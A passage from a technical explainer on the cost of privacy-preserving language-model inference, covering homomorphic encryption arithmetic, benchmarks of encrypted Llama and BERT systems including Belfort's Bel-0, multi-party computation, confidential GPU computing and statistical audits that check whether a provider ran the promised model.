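| (1, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 1, 2, 3) | (4, 0, 0, 0) |

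The products add up to (9, 19, 9, 11), which is $Mx$. This takes three rotations and one level.

The baby-step giant-step method saves another rotation. In the baby step, the server makes only one rotated copy of $x$, shifted by one place. It multiplies the top two diagonals by $x$ and this copy, as before. It then does the same with the bottom two diagonals, which it has shifted in advance. That shift requires no encrypted work because the diagonals are unencrypted. The sum of the bottom two products is (2, 2, 4, 8). In the giant step, the server rotates this sum by two places to get (4, 8, 2, 2), the total of the last two rows in the table.

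The saving grows with the size of the matrix. If a vector of 4,096 numbers exactly filled a ciphertext, the counts would be:

| Method | Rotations | Multiplications | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row by row | 49,152 | 8,192 | 2 |
| Diagonals | 4,095 | 4,096 | 1 |
| Baby-step giant-step | 126 | 4,096 | 1 |

Garimella, Neda and colleagues (2025) compared the methods in *Network and Compiler Optimizations for Efficient Linear Algebra Kernels*, using Orion, a framework that converts ordinary PyTorch models into encrypted programs. They used a stronger version of the row method that packs several rows together, but it still needed 24,579 rotations for the first feed-forward matrix in a block of Llama 3 8B, compared with 272 for baby-step giant-step. Baby-step giant-step was up to 13.7 times as fast on the matrices they tested. The speedup is much smaller than the 90-fold drop in rotations, presumably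 because the multiplications remain.

A vector of 4,096 numbers fills an eighth of a ciphertext with 32,768 slots. Yu and colleagues fill the rest with seven more copies of the vector, so that one multiplication covers eight diagonals of the matrix. They also interleave the copies so that a single rotation moves all of them correctly. Multiplying the vector by a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix then takes 512 multiplications and 52 rotations, compared with 4,096 and 375 if zeros fill the empty slots. At level 4 on a CPU, this takes 1.33 seconds, and they estimate that the version with zeros would take 15.8 seconds.

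Even with this efficient packing, the encrypted product takes about 3,400 times as long as the ordinary one, before any bootstrapping. Its multiplications and rotations take about 57 milliseconds, based on the A100 timings at level 4. In an ordinary run for one user, the same GPU takes only about 0.017 milliseconds, the time to read this matrix from memory. The gap is wider on a busy server, because ordinary inference can batch different customers' tokens, while an encrypted server can't pack them into one ciphertext, since each customer has a different key.

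### Key switching, transforms and memory

Multiplying two ciphertexts takes several times as long as multiplying one by readable numbers. The algebra shows why:

$$(c_0 + c_1 s)(d_0 + d_1 s) = c_0 d_0 + (c_0 d_1 + c_1 d_0)s + c_1 d_1 s^2.$$

The result has three parts instead of two, and decryption multiplies the last part by $s^2$. If the server left it like that, ciphertexts would get longer with every multiplication. The server therefore performs key switching, which uses an encrypted form of $s^2$ that the customer supplied in advance to convert the last part into an ordinary pair that can be decrypted with $s$. Rotations also need key switching, because rotating the slots rearranges the secret key too.

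Key switching takes about 70 per cent of the running time of CKKS programs, according to *Dataflow-Oriented Classification and Performance Analysis of GPU-Accelerated Homomorphic Encryption* (2026). To keep the error small, the server splits the ciphertext into a few pieces and multiplies each by its own part of the key. With three pieces and a 1,750-bit modulus, one key takes up about 86 MB. Each rotation distance needs a separate key, so baby-step giant-step needs far more keys than the row method, which rotates only by powers of two.

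Multiplying two polynomials with 65,536 coefficients term by term would take 4.3 billion multiplications. A number-theoretic transform, the whole-number version of the Fourier transform, converts each polynomial into its values at 65,536 points, which the server can multiply pair by pair. Including the conversions, the product takes about 1.6 million multiplications. The server stores each 1,500-bit coefficient as its remainders on division by several primes that each fit in a machine word, so it repeats this process for each prime. Key switching requires changing the set of primes, which the server can do only on coefficients, so it has to keep converting between values and coefficients.

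Daksha and colleagues measured four encrypted programs on an A100 and found that these transforms took 66 per cent of the time. As with proofs, the numbers are too wide for the GPU's matrix units, so software that uses these units must split them into 8-bit pieces and recombine the results. In one implementation they cite, splitting and recombining took nearly 40 per cent of the transform's time.

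The team took that measurement after applying known methods to reduce memory traffic, which often limits speed more than arithmetic does. Adding two ciphertexts at level 13 means reading both and writing a third. If each remainder takes a 64-bit word, that is about 44 MB, which an A100 needs at least 22 microseconds to move. Yu and colleagues measured 35 microseconds for the addition, so moving data takes most of that time. Garimella and colleagues found that the basic CKKS operations perform only about 0.1 integer operations per byte moved to or from memory. At that rate, the 48 CPU cores in their test would need more than 1,100 GB of data a second to run at full speed. Garimella's team had switched off the CPU's vector instructions, which slows arithmetic, so memory would probably limit a normal setup even more. *Theodosian* (2025) describes the same "memory wall" on GPUs.

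### Refreshing a ciphertext

At level 0, the modulus has shrunk to a single small prime $q$. The server doesn't have the key, so it can't decrypt the ciphertext and encrypt it again. Instead, it starts bootstrapping by treating the same coefficients as numbers modulo the large $Q$. The sums no longer wrap round at $q$, so decryption would now give $m + qk$, where $k$ is an unknown polynomial with small integer coefficients.

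The server has to remove $qk$ while it is still encrypted. Taking the remainder on division by $q$ would do this, but that function jumps at regular intervals, so no polynomial matches it exactly. The server uses a polynomial that approximates it at the values $m + qk$ can take. It also needs matrix products to move the coefficients into slots beforehand and back afterwards.

In Yu and colleagues' setup, the modulus has room for 28 levels. Bootstrapping uses 15 of them: four to move the coefficients into slots, eight to compute the remainder and three to move the coefficients back. That leaves 13 for the model. Bootstrapping to level 13 takes about as long as 200 rotations at that level.

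*FIDESlib* (2025) says that bootstrapping takes more than half the running time of a typical encrypted program on a GPU. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, Yu and colleagues report that bootstrapping takes 1.78 of 3.02 seconds on a GPU and 360 of 478 seconds on a CPU. These shares overlap with those for key switching and transforms, because bootstrapping consists largely of rotations and multiplications. Those operations need key switching, and key switching needs transforms.

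Choosing where to bootstrap can save time, since refreshing to a lower level speeds up both the bootstrapping and the operations that follow. Yu and colleagues claim that their placement method cuts bootstrapping time by a factor of 1.98, but their own measurements don't seem to support this. The factor matches the drop in the planning program's running time, from 463 to 234 milliseconds. The layer spends 360.2 seconds on bootstrapping with or without the new placement, and its total time falls by about 9 per cent.

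### Turning functions into polynomials

A server that can only add and multiply can compute only polynomials, so activation functions, softmax and normalisation need polynomial approximations. A more accurate approximation usually has a higher degree. Each multiplication can at most double the degree, so the degree-127 polynomial that Garimella and colleagues used for GPT-2's activation function needs at least seven levels.

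Softmax and normalisation also involve division. To find $1/a$ for a number $a$ between 0 and 1, the server can set $e = 1-a$ and use the Goldschmidt method:

$$\frac{1}{a} \approx (1+e)(1+e^2)(1+e^4)\cdots$$

For $a = 0.6$, the first three factors give 1.666, close to the true value of 1.667. For $a = 0.01$, they give 7.7 instead of 100, and the server needs about ten factors to get close. Each factor uses about one level, so designers scale the inputs to keep them away from zero.

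They can do this only if they know the input range in advance. In one late layer of Llama 3 8B, Yu and colleagues recorded softmax inputs from −17.6 to 67.5, whose exponentials span 37 orders of magnitude. Ordinary software subtracts the largest input first, but finding the largest of a set of encrypted numbers is slow.

Yu and colleagues compared approximations from several systems. On Llama's inputs, MOAI's simple series for exponentials gave softmax results with a typical error above 1, which makes them useless because softmax outputs lie between 0 and 1. But for Llama's activation function, MOAI's polynomial used seven levels and was almost as accurate as the ten-level one in *Cachemir*. An older system, NEXUS, used 14 levels and was much less accurate than either.

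Good approximations hardly affect the model's quality. With those in *Cachemir*, Llama 3 8B matched the original model's perplexity of 8.83 on a standard set of encyclopaedia articles, without retraining. But *Cachemir* fitted its polynomials to ranges measured on sample inputs. A polynomial can quickly become very inaccurate outside its range, so an unusual prompt could produce nonsense, and the server could not detect it.

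### Removing the activation function

Garimella and colleagues tried removing the activation function from GPT-2's feed-forward blocks. This let them replace each block's two matrices with their product, a single smaller matrix computed in advance. They trained each version from scratch on 2.1 billion tokens of computer code.

| Feed-forward block | Encrypted time per block | Perplexity | Ordinary arithmetic in these blocks |
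|---|---|---|---|
| With activation function | 62.21 s | 2.688 | 14.5 billion operations |
| Without it | 14.86 s | 3.376 | 14.5 billion operations |
| Without it, matrices merged | 5.43 s | 3.342 | 1.8 billion operations |

The block became 11.46 times as fast overall. Removing the activation function, and the bootstrapping it required, made it about four times as fast, and merging the matrices accounts for the rest of the speedup. But perplexity rose by 24 per cent, a large drop in quality compared with the tiny changes from Yu and colleagues' approximations. The team suggests training methods that might recover some of that quality.

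The factor of 11.46 also overstates how much the overhead ratio falls, because an ordinary server could run the merged model too, with an eighth of the arithmetic in these blocks. If the ordinary server's running time for these blocks also fell to an eighth, the overhead ratio for an encrypted block would fall by a factor of only about 1.4.

### Choosing the next token

At each decoding step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary and picks one. The simplest rule is to pick the highest-scoring token, but comparing two encrypted numbers requires evaluating a deep polynomial that approximates the sign of their difference. A knockout tournament among the 151,936 tokens of Qwen2.5 would need 18 rounds of these comparisons.

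Avitan, Baruch and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data*, avoid comparisons with a method called CutMax. It replaces each score $y$ with

$$\left(\frac{y-\mu}{c\,\sigma}+1\right)^{p},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores, and $c$ and $p$ are fixed numbers. With $c=5$ and $p=11$, the scores 1, 2, 3 and 6 become about 0.07, 0.29, 1 and 21.3, so the top token already has 94 per cent of the total. After about four rounds on a real vocabulary, nearly all of the total belongs to one token.

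In tests, CutMax picked the right token for all 100 prompts. It took 3.4 seconds on one H100 for a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens and 4.6 seconds for one of 151,936. This is reportedly 24 to 35 times as fast as NEXUS in waiting time. But NEXUS handled 32 inputs at once on four older A100s, so CutMax uses only about three to four times less GPU time per token. Choosing the tokens of a 200-token reply would still take 11 to 15 minutes.

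The server can pick tokens at random, as most chat services do, by adding unencrypted random noise to the encrypted scores before running CutMax. Avitan and colleagues also propose a noise distribution meant to imitate nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a set total, such as 90 per cent. Their method never picked a token outside this group, while standard noise did so 9.3 per cent of the time, but this doesn't show that their method picks tokens within the group at the right rates. Their noise is always between 0 and 1, so a token more than 1 point below the top score can never be picked, even if it is over a third as likely as the top token.

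The server could send the encrypted scores back and let the customer's device choose the next token. But the device would have to stay online and download several megabytes per token, and the provider would reveal the model's scores for its whole vocabulary.

Once either side has chosen the token, the model needs the list of numbers that represents it. Garimella and colleagues point out that most encrypted systems assume the customer has already looked up this list, although the table containing it belongs to the provider's model.

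### Keeping the attention cache

The attention cache stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for each token. Under encryption these results are ciphertexts, and the server has to multiply them by other ciphertexts, which is slower than multiplying by unencrypted weights. With Orion, multiplying two encrypted 64 by 64 matrices takes 894 rotations and 67 to 172 seconds, depending on the level.

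The cache also grows by one token at a time, while earlier packing methods assumed a fixed size. Yu and colleagues put the keys of eight tokens in each ciphertext and leave gaps that later tokens can fill. They spread each token's values over many ciphertexts so the results of attention are in the right slots for the next matrix product. For one layer of Llama 3 8B and a text of 512 tokens, they estimate that even a simple cache makes decoding 28 times as fast as it is in MOAI, which recomputes everything.

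However, the cache needs about 17 GB of memory for 1,024 tokens, compared with 0.13 GB in ordinary inference. The weights need even more. They aren't encrypted, but the server has to store them as polynomials to multiply them by ciphertexts. This expands Llama 3 8B from 16 GB to hundreds of gigabytes, more than a single A100 can hold.

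## What encrypted inference costs in 2026

Most published times for encrypted language models cover a single pass through the model, which is enough for only the first token of a reply. The times below for THOR, AEGIS, TurboFHE and THEMIS are for one pass, while those for Cachemir and Belfort's Bel-0 are for generating text.

### One encrypted pass

Researchers often test on BERT-Base, an older 110-million-parameter model that classifies text but doesn't write it. THOR took 602 seconds to run all of BERT-Base under encryption on 128 tokens, using one A100 GPU. AEGIS took 745 seconds on an A100 with less memory. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang et al., 2026) lists both times and reports 24.6 seconds on one A100 for its own system.

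TurboFHE is a compiler that keeps THOR's packing, polynomials and encryption settings, assigns operations to GPUs, and selects which data stays in each GPU's memory. The 24.5-fold speedup therefore comes from running the same method more efficiently, and much of it seems to predate TurboFHE. The TurboFHE paper also reports that THOR's program took 5.16 seconds on one A100 with Cerium, an earlier open-source framework. That seems to be the average time for one of BERT's 12 layers, so the whole model would take about 62 seconds. If so, Cerium's software made THOR nearly 10 times faster, and TurboFHE made it another 2.5 times faster. THOR's time on one GPU has reportedly fallen from about 10 minutes to about 2 in the FHE Benchmarking Suite, a shared set of test programs.

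Llama 3 8B has over 70 times as many parameters as BERT-Base. The table gives times for one pass over 128 encrypted tokens.

| System | Hardware | Time | GPU-seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| THOR's method, adapted to Llama | One H100 | 1,651.9 s | 12.9 |
| THEMIS | One H100 | 366.4 s | 2.9 |
| Sylph | One RTX PRO 6000 | 116 s | 0.9 |
| TurboFHE | One RTX PRO 6000 | 85.3 s | 0.7 |
| TurboFHE | One H100 | 94.5 s | 0.7 |
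| TurboFHE | Eight H100s | 25.3 s | 1.6 |

The first two rows come from *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026). When the team adapted THOR's method to Llama, the slowest part of the matrix products was converting the unencrypted weights into polynomials. The polynomials for the whole model don't fit in one GPU's memory, so the server has to make them during the run. THEMIS, the team's own system, arranges the ciphertexts so that it can use each converted piece of the weights on several of them. It also produces the attention scores in the layout that softmax needs, and the softmax results in the layout that the next product needs, so it doesn't have to rearrange them in between. Its peak GPU memory use is 58.9 GiB. The times exclude the work on the customer's device, which looks up the list of numbers for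 each token and encrypts it.

Both Llama systems must also handle extreme values, which force the server to use higher-degree polynomials. Language models tend to produce these values at the first few tokens of a text, so if the server puts a fixed, public prefix before the customer's prompt, the extreme values fall mostly on the prefix. The server can compute the prefix's results in advance, without encryption. TurboFHE's Llama test includes two such public tokens. A second method is to multiply the weights by a rotation matrix in advance, which spreads a large value in one position over many positions and adds no encrypted work.

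Fan and colleagues checked whether ranges measured on one kind of text hold for another. Across the model's layers, the typical large value was the same size on general web text as on encyclopaedia articles, but some individual layers differed, so they widened the ranges and added checks for values outside them. This should reduce the risk that an unusual prompt produces nonsense, but both collections were ordinary English, so the risk can't be ruled out for other inputs such as computer code.

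TurboFHE is almost four times as fast as THEMIS on the same type of GPU. It uses Sylph's design, which You and colleagues rebuilt from the Sylph paper because the code isn't public. Sylph's packing seems far better suited to large models than THOR's. On one H100, TurboFHE takes 15 seconds to run BERT with THOR's method and 94.5 seconds to run Llama with Sylph's. Llama takes only about six times as long, although it is over 70 times the size of BERT.

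An H100 needs at least 4.8 milliseconds to read the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model, and it can process all 128 prompt tokens in that time. For a request running alone, the overhead could be as high as 20,000 times for TurboFHE and 76,000 times for THEMIS. Real servers take slightly longer than 4.8 milliseconds, so the true ratios are somewhat lower.

Adding GPUs shortens the wait but increases the total GPU time. Eight H100s run TurboFHE's Llama pass 3.7 times as fast as one, so they use about twice as much GPU time. GPUs that share a ciphertext have to exchange data whenever key switching changes the set of primes. On RTX 4090s, which have slow connections between them, TurboFHE refreshes a ciphertext no faster with eight GPUs than with one. The speedup also depends on the program. On eight A100s, TurboFHE reached 79 per cent of the ideal speedup with Cerium's version of Llama,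 compared with 48 per cent with the Sylph version.

### From one pass to a written reply

Cachemir takes 3.02 seconds per layer to generate a token on a GPU, or about 97 seconds for Llama's 32 layers. At that rate, a 200-token reply would take more than five hours. On a CPU, a single token would take over four hours.

Bel-0, which Belfort released on 30 November 2026, writes the same reply in about two minutes. According to *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026), it runs Llama 3.1 8B on eight B200 GPUs, starts answering within five seconds and then generates about two tokens a second. Belfort's *Current limitations* gives a more exact speed of 1.7 tokens a second. *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Bel-0 uses CKKS at a stated security level of 128 bits, keeps the model's original weights and chooses each token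 under encryption.

At 1.7 tokens a second, Bel-0 uses 4.7 GPU-seconds per token, about a twentieth of Cachemir's figure. Hardware probably explains a factor of four, since memory speed often limits encrypted programs and a B200 reads memory about four times as fast as the A100 used for Cachemir. Better software would account for the remaining factor of five. Belfort must also have a quick way of choosing tokens, because CutMax took 4.6 seconds on one H100 for a vocabulary of similar size. That is nearly all of Bel-0's GPU time per token, although the H100 is slower than the B200.

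De Poorter, Belfort's chief executive, says Bel-0 is more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes. Bel-0's wait per token is about 160 times shorter than Cachemir's, so he is presumably comparing it with a faster prototype.

Bel-0 uses much less GPU time per token to read a prompt than to write a reply. If the prompt has 128 tokens and the first output token appears after five seconds, the eight GPUs use about 0.3 GPU-seconds per prompt token, a fifteenth of the time per output token. During prefill, the server can pack numbers from many tokens into one ciphertext, but during decode it has only one token's 4,096 numbers to fill 32,768 slots. Belfort recommends Bel-0 for jobs that can wait, such as classifying documents, extracting fields or summarising records overnight. Classification suits it best because the reply can be a single token.

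*Fully Homomorphic Encryption on Llama 3 model for privacy preserving LLM inference* (Abdennebi, Kara and Lahlou, 2026) reports a speed far outside this range: about 80 tokens a second for Llama 3 on a CPU, over 40 times as fast as Bel-0 on eight GPUs. Even ordinary inference at that speed would have to read about 1,280 GB of 16-bit weights a second, more than most CPUs can. The system reportedly encrypts only the attention step, so its speed isn't comparable with a fully encrypted model's.

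### Four ratios for Bel-0

Bel-0's overhead ranges from a factor of 70 to about 94,000, depending on what it is compared with. The table uses Belfort's speed of 1.7 tokens a second in every row but the first, which uses the rounded figures from WIRED that Clubic cites.

| Comparison | Calculation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Writing speed for one user | 140 ÷ 2 | 70 |
| Running cost, as reported by WIRED | – | over 600 |
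| GPU time, against one B200 serving one user at its memory limit | 8 × 500 ÷ 1.7 | 2,350 |
| GPU time, against eight fully loaded B200s | 160,403 ÷ 1.7 | 94,000 |

The ratio of 70 doesn't account for the eight GPUs working on the reply. If the ordinary chatbot needs one GPU to write 140 tokens a second for one user, the ratio in GPU time is 560 when Bel-0 writes 2 tokens a second and about 660 when it writes 1.7. This may well be how the estimate of over 600 arose, although the published accounts don't give the calculation.

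A provider would not normally devote a GPU to one user, so the last row uses the MLPerf result for Llama 3.1 8B on eight B200s, the same model on the same number and type of GPUs. That test has no response-time limits, so a chat service would be slower, but at half the speed the ratio would still be 47,000. A much larger model can also reach high throughput. In the same benchmark, NVIDIA lists 93,071 tokens a second on eight B200s for gpt-oss-120B, which has many times as many parameters but uses only a small fraction of them for each token.

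The largest ratio is the most relevant to a provider deciding whether to offer encrypted inference, because each GPU running Bel-0 could instead serve many ordinary customers. Part of that ratio comes from Bel-0 serving one user at a time. Batching accounts for the factor of about 40 between the last two rows.

### Two thousand dollars per million tokens

Bel-0 reportedly produces 440 output tokens per dollar. That is about $2,270 per million tokens, or 45 cents for a 200-token reply.

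The figure of 440 tokens per dollar assumes cheap GPUs. Bel-0 generates 1.7 to 2 tokens a second on eight B200s, or 6,120 to 7,200 an hour. At 440 tokens per dollar, the eight GPUs would cost $14 to $16 an hour, or $1.74 to $2.05 each. Solberg's tests of Sable used a price of $2.50 an hour for an RTX PRO 6000, whose memory is only a fifth as fast as a B200's. If a B200 cost $4 an hour, Bel-0's tokens would cost $4,400 to $5,200 per million.

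The eight B200s in the MLPerf test would generate ordinary Llama 3.1 8B tokens for about 2.4 cents per million at the lower implied GPU price. Measured costs for other models on the B200 are similar or higher. NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习产品性能中心*, a Chinese-language page on data-centre performance, puts gpt-oss-120B at about 2 cents per million tokens. SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H100 FP8 on MiniMax-M2.5* reports 9 cents for a larger model when each user receives 110 tokens a second.

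These figures cover only the cost of running the GPUs, and a provider would add its other expenses and a profit. If a provider charged 10 cents per million tokens for ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, Bel-0 would still be about 23,000 times as expensive. A customer who paid 45 cents for a private reply could get an ordinary one for a small fraction of a cent.

Belfort estimates that several users sharing one B200 could get 2,800 tokens per dollar, or $357 per million. This would be a sixfold improvement. Some of it would probably come just from not splitting each request across eight GPUs, since splitting doubled the GPU time in TurboFHE's tests on H100s. The server could also use each converted piece of the weights on several customers' ciphertexts, even though their different keys prevent it from packing their data into one ciphertext.

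Separate keys could make sharing difficult, though. Each secret key needs its own set of evaluation keys, which let the server compute on the ciphertexts, and each set takes about 45 GB. A B200 has 180 GB of memory, so four sets would leave no room for the model. The estimate may depend on colleagues sharing an organisation's key, or on moving keys in from the host's memory as needed. Belfort plans to serve several users at once in a production release in 2027. Even at $357 per million tokens, encrypted inference would cost about 15,000 times as much as ordinary inference on the fully loaded B200s.

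### The limits of the preview

Bel-0 accepts prompts of at most 128 tokens, and the prompt and reply together can't exceed 513 tokens. The earlier example request, with its 1,000-token prompt, would not fit. The encrypted attention cache has to stay in GPU memory and grows with every token, so Belfort fixed a small size for the preview. To allow longer texts, Belfort would have to split the prompt and cache across several ciphertexts, adapt attention to work across them, and adjust the precision of its encrypted calculations. Each question now starts a new conversation, but the same changes would allow follow-up questions.

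The shared secret key removes the preview's privacy. Belfort has published the seed from which it generated the key, so the company and anyone else who intercepts an encrypted prompt can decrypt it. Belfort tells people to send only test data. It chose to share a key for the demonstration, but the method doesn't require this, and testers have already run Bel-0 with their own keys. Individual keys require setup that the preview avoids. A customer would need about an hour to create the keys and another hour to upload 45 GB of evaluation keys at 100 megabits a second. With a million customers, the provider would have to store 45 million GB of these keys.

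After that, the network traffic is small. A request adds about 0.5 MB, nearly all of it the encrypted prompt, and streaming a 100-token answer raises the total to 1.4 MB. Converting 128 tokens into lists of 4,096 numbers each produces over 500,000 numbers, too many to encrypt in half a megabyte. The customer's device therefore probably encrypts something more compact, such as the tokens' positions in the vocabulary, and the server looks up the lists. In THEMIS, the device does the lookup.

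Belfort acknowledges that Bel-0 doesn't prove that Llama 3.1 8B produced the answer, and adds that conventional cloud services don't offer such proof either. The comparison is fair, but a company that buys encryption because it doesn't trust its provider has more reason than most to want proof. The server also sees the network address each request came from.

The quality of Bel-0's answers is typical of a small model. According to Clubic, when a WIRED reporter asked where to have lunch in one part of Brooklyn, Bel-0 listed restaurants scattered across New York. Encryption probably didn't cause the error, since an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model also makes mistakes like this.

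### Small models that are already practical

Google's HEIR project gives a better picture of what companies can encrypt today. Its card-fraud network has an overhead ratio of 4,000 but takes only 2 seconds per transaction. At that speed, one CPU thread could check 43,200 transactions a day, and if a CPU core costs 5 cents an hour, each check costs about 0.003 cents. A bank could use it to review payments after they go through, with more threads if it needs to check many at once. Two seconds may be too long when a customer is waiting at a till.

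Other small networks that take a short list of numbers and return a score should be similar if they are also shallow enough to avoid bootstrapping. These might include networks for credit scoring or for estimating a patient's risk from a few test results.

Text classifiers the size of BERT are somewhat harder to justify. TurboFHE takes 15 seconds per text on one H100, which costs 1.25 cents at $3 an hour, so a hospital could sort 10,000 short notes for $125. Using eight H100s would cut the wait for each note to 4.94 seconds but raise the cost to 3.3 cents. These costs seem bearable for records that a hospital can't send anywhere in readable form, if 128 tokens are enough and nobody needs the result immediately.

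### Splitting the computation between servers

Secure multi-party computation hides a prompt by splitting it into shares and sending them to separate servers that don't pool their data. To hide the number 7, for instance, the customer's device could send 30 to one server and −23 to another. Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a fixed number, so either share alone looks random. If both servers have a weight of 5, each can multiply its share by 5 without communicating with the other, which gives 150 and −115. The customer's device adds these to get 35.

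Multiplying two secret numbers requires the servers to talk to each other. Suppose they hold shares of $x=7$ and $y=4$, and also shares of three random numbers prepared in advance: $a=2$, $b=3$ and their product $ab=6$. They reveal to each other only the differences $x-a=5$ and $y-b=1$, and then use

$$xy = ab + (x-a)\,b + (y-b)\,a + (x-a)(y-b) = 6 + 15 + 2 + 5 = 28.$$

Each server computes its own share of the right-hand side, so neither learns $x$, $y$ or the result. The servers must use fresh random numbers every time, because reusing them would reveal how the secrets are related.

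The arithmetic is close to ordinary arithmetic and needs no bootstrapping, so the servers do far less computation than with homomorphic encryption. However, they have to exchange messages to multiply secret numbers, as attention requires, and functions such as softmax need many exchanges one after another. As an illustration, if each layer needed 50 rounds of messages, a 32-layer model would need 1,600 rounds for each token. The delays would total 0.16 seconds inside one data centre, at 0.1 milliseconds per round, and 48 seconds between countries, at 30 milliseconds per round. Limited bandwidth adds to the wait, because the servers have to exchange masked versions of large tables of numbers.

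Hybrid protocols use homomorphic encryption for the matrix products and multi-party computation for the functions between them. Converting a ciphertext to secret shares and back produces a fresh ciphertext, which avoids the slowest step of fully homomorphic inference. The servers can also calculate the functions on the shares without deep polynomials. Fan and colleagues list Iron, PUMA, BOLT and BumbleBee among the multi-party and hybrid systems. PUMA has run the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama.

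Such protocols also require the customer to trust that the two servers won't pool their shares, which would let them read the prompt. The customer therefore gains no privacy if one company controls both. The customer's own device can replace the second server, but then it has to stay online and exchange data while the reply is generated. With Bel-0, the device sends one encrypted prompt and waits for the answer.

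## Cheaper checks and what they give up

Customers can get some of the assurance of a proof or of encryption at much lower cost if they trust something besides cryptography, such as a chip maker, an auditor with a copy of the model, a statistical pattern in neural networks, or a second provider.

### Trusted hardware

In a trusted execution environment, the provider runs the model in a virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's software never receives. The hardware also encrypts data moving between the processor and the GPUs, and between GPUs.

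Attestation shows that the machine is in this state. NVIDIA puts a private signing key into each GPU at the factory. The GPU uses this key to sign a report on its own state, and the processor adds measurements of the software it has loaded. A verification service compares both with reference values for approved versions. If they match, the model's owner can release the key that decrypts the weights. This normally happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't slow down individual requests. The provider can also keep its ordinary floating-point model, which avoids the rounding problem that affects proofs.

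NVIDIA reported in 2026 that confidential inference reaches up to 98 per cent of normal performance. In its own tests, it ran Qwen3.5-397B on B300 GPUs with 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. Throughput fell by 1.0 to 7.5 per cent, and by more than 2 per cent in 12 of the 14 combinations. The average loss was 4.9 per cent with 1,024-token prompts and 2.8 per cent with 8,192-token prompts.

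*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports similar results on B200s. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably has an interest in the technology, but they were careful to use the same machine, disks and GPUs for each pair of runs and change only the confidential mode. With 1,024-token prompts and 2,048-token replies, a 229-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model lost about 1.5 per cent of its throughput on four GPUs and 3 per cent on eight. The loss on eight GPUs rose to 14.4 per cent when replies had only 256 tokens, because the GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data during prefill and a short reply leaves little decoding to spread that delay over.

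Unsuitable software can cause much larger losses. The processor sends commands to the GPU, and confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds to each. An unmodified vLLM sent about 185 commands per decoding step, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5. Unmodified SGLang lost 34 to 39 per cent of its throughput on one GPU, because the GPU had to wait after every token while the processor copied the result. When Asad and Grunseid moved that copy to a background thread, a larger model lost less than 1 per cent at every load they tried.

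*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports higher losses from tests at Mozilla. On one H100 in Google's cloud, throughput fell by 15.0 per cent for Mistral-7B and 17.5 per cent for Qwen3-30B-A3B. (The paper gives 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because it divides by the lower, confidential rate.) The time to first token rose by 22 and 28 per cent respectively. The team did not profile the cause, so the losses could come from software that lacks the fixes for confidential mode. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025), from ETH Zurich, reports losses of 4 to 8 per cent on H100s, which shrank as batches and inputs grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes the same trend on an H200.

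Even a loss of 39 per cent means an overhead ratio of only about 1.6, so for most providers the decision depends on security rather than cost. These benchmarks measure only speed. Pal and colleagues note that attacks on trusted hardware can undermine its confidentiality, its attestation or both. Physical attacks remain a weakness, and the provider, whom the customer doesn't trust, often keeps the machine in its own building. Anyone who extracted a chip's signing key could sign false reports about what the machine was running.

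### Rerunning the model

An auditor who has the weights can rerun a request and compare the results. But honest runs can differ too, because GPUs add numbers in an order that depends on the hardware and on how many requests they are handling, and the order affects the rounding. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test in which a model that always picked its top-ranked token gave 80 different replies to the same prompt sent 1,000 times.

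Their main method, Token-DiFR, measures whether a difference is small enough to be rounding. Many servers choose a random token by giving each candidate $i$ a total

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

and picking the highest. Here $\ell_i$ is the model's score for the token, $T$ is the temperature, which sets how random the choice is, and $g_i$ is a random number generated from a seed. If the auditor uses the same seed, every $g_i$ is identical, so an honest provider's totals can differ from the auditor's only through rounding. More than 98 per cent of tokens then match.

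For a token that doesn't match, the auditor calculates how far the total for the provider's token falls below the highest total. Suppose the auditor's totals are 9.31 for "cat" and 9.30 for "dog", and the provider wrote "dog". Rounding could easily explain that gap of 0.01, but a gap of 3 would be much harder to explain. The auditor averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold set from honest runs on different machines.

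The auditor can check a reply without generating it again, by passing the prompt and reply through the model together, as in prefill. Karvonen and colleagues say prefill often has three to five times the throughput of decode. For the request used earlier for FlashProve, with an 824-token prompt and a 200-token reply, the check would take about 40 per cent as much GPU time as the request did, if prefill runs at 7,900 tokens a second per GPU and decode at 1,000. Checking one request in 100 would add about 0.4 per cent to total GPU time. The provider does no extra work and can't tell which requests an auditor will check later.

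The team tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and measured detection by AUC, a score on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, while limiting false alarms to 1 per cent. Token-DiFR detected a model secretly reduced to 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a provider that lowered the precision of only the attention cache. A provider can fool a simpler test, which checks how likely the reply's tokens are, by adjusting the temperature of a 4-bit model, but Token-DiFR still detected that model.

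The check detects small changes less reliably when the honest machines differ from one another. With Qwen3-30B-A3B on a mix of GPU types, a simple average of the gaps did not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0. Giving more weight to rare, large gaps solved this.

Somebody other than the provider must hold the weights and read the prompts being checked. This is easy for open models, because a customer can send prompts at temperature zero, which makes the seed irrelevant, and rerun them on a trusted machine. A company with secret weights would have to give them to an auditor, though the company could use the method to check a cloud service that hosts its model. Like other statistical audits, the method also provides little evidence about a single short answer.

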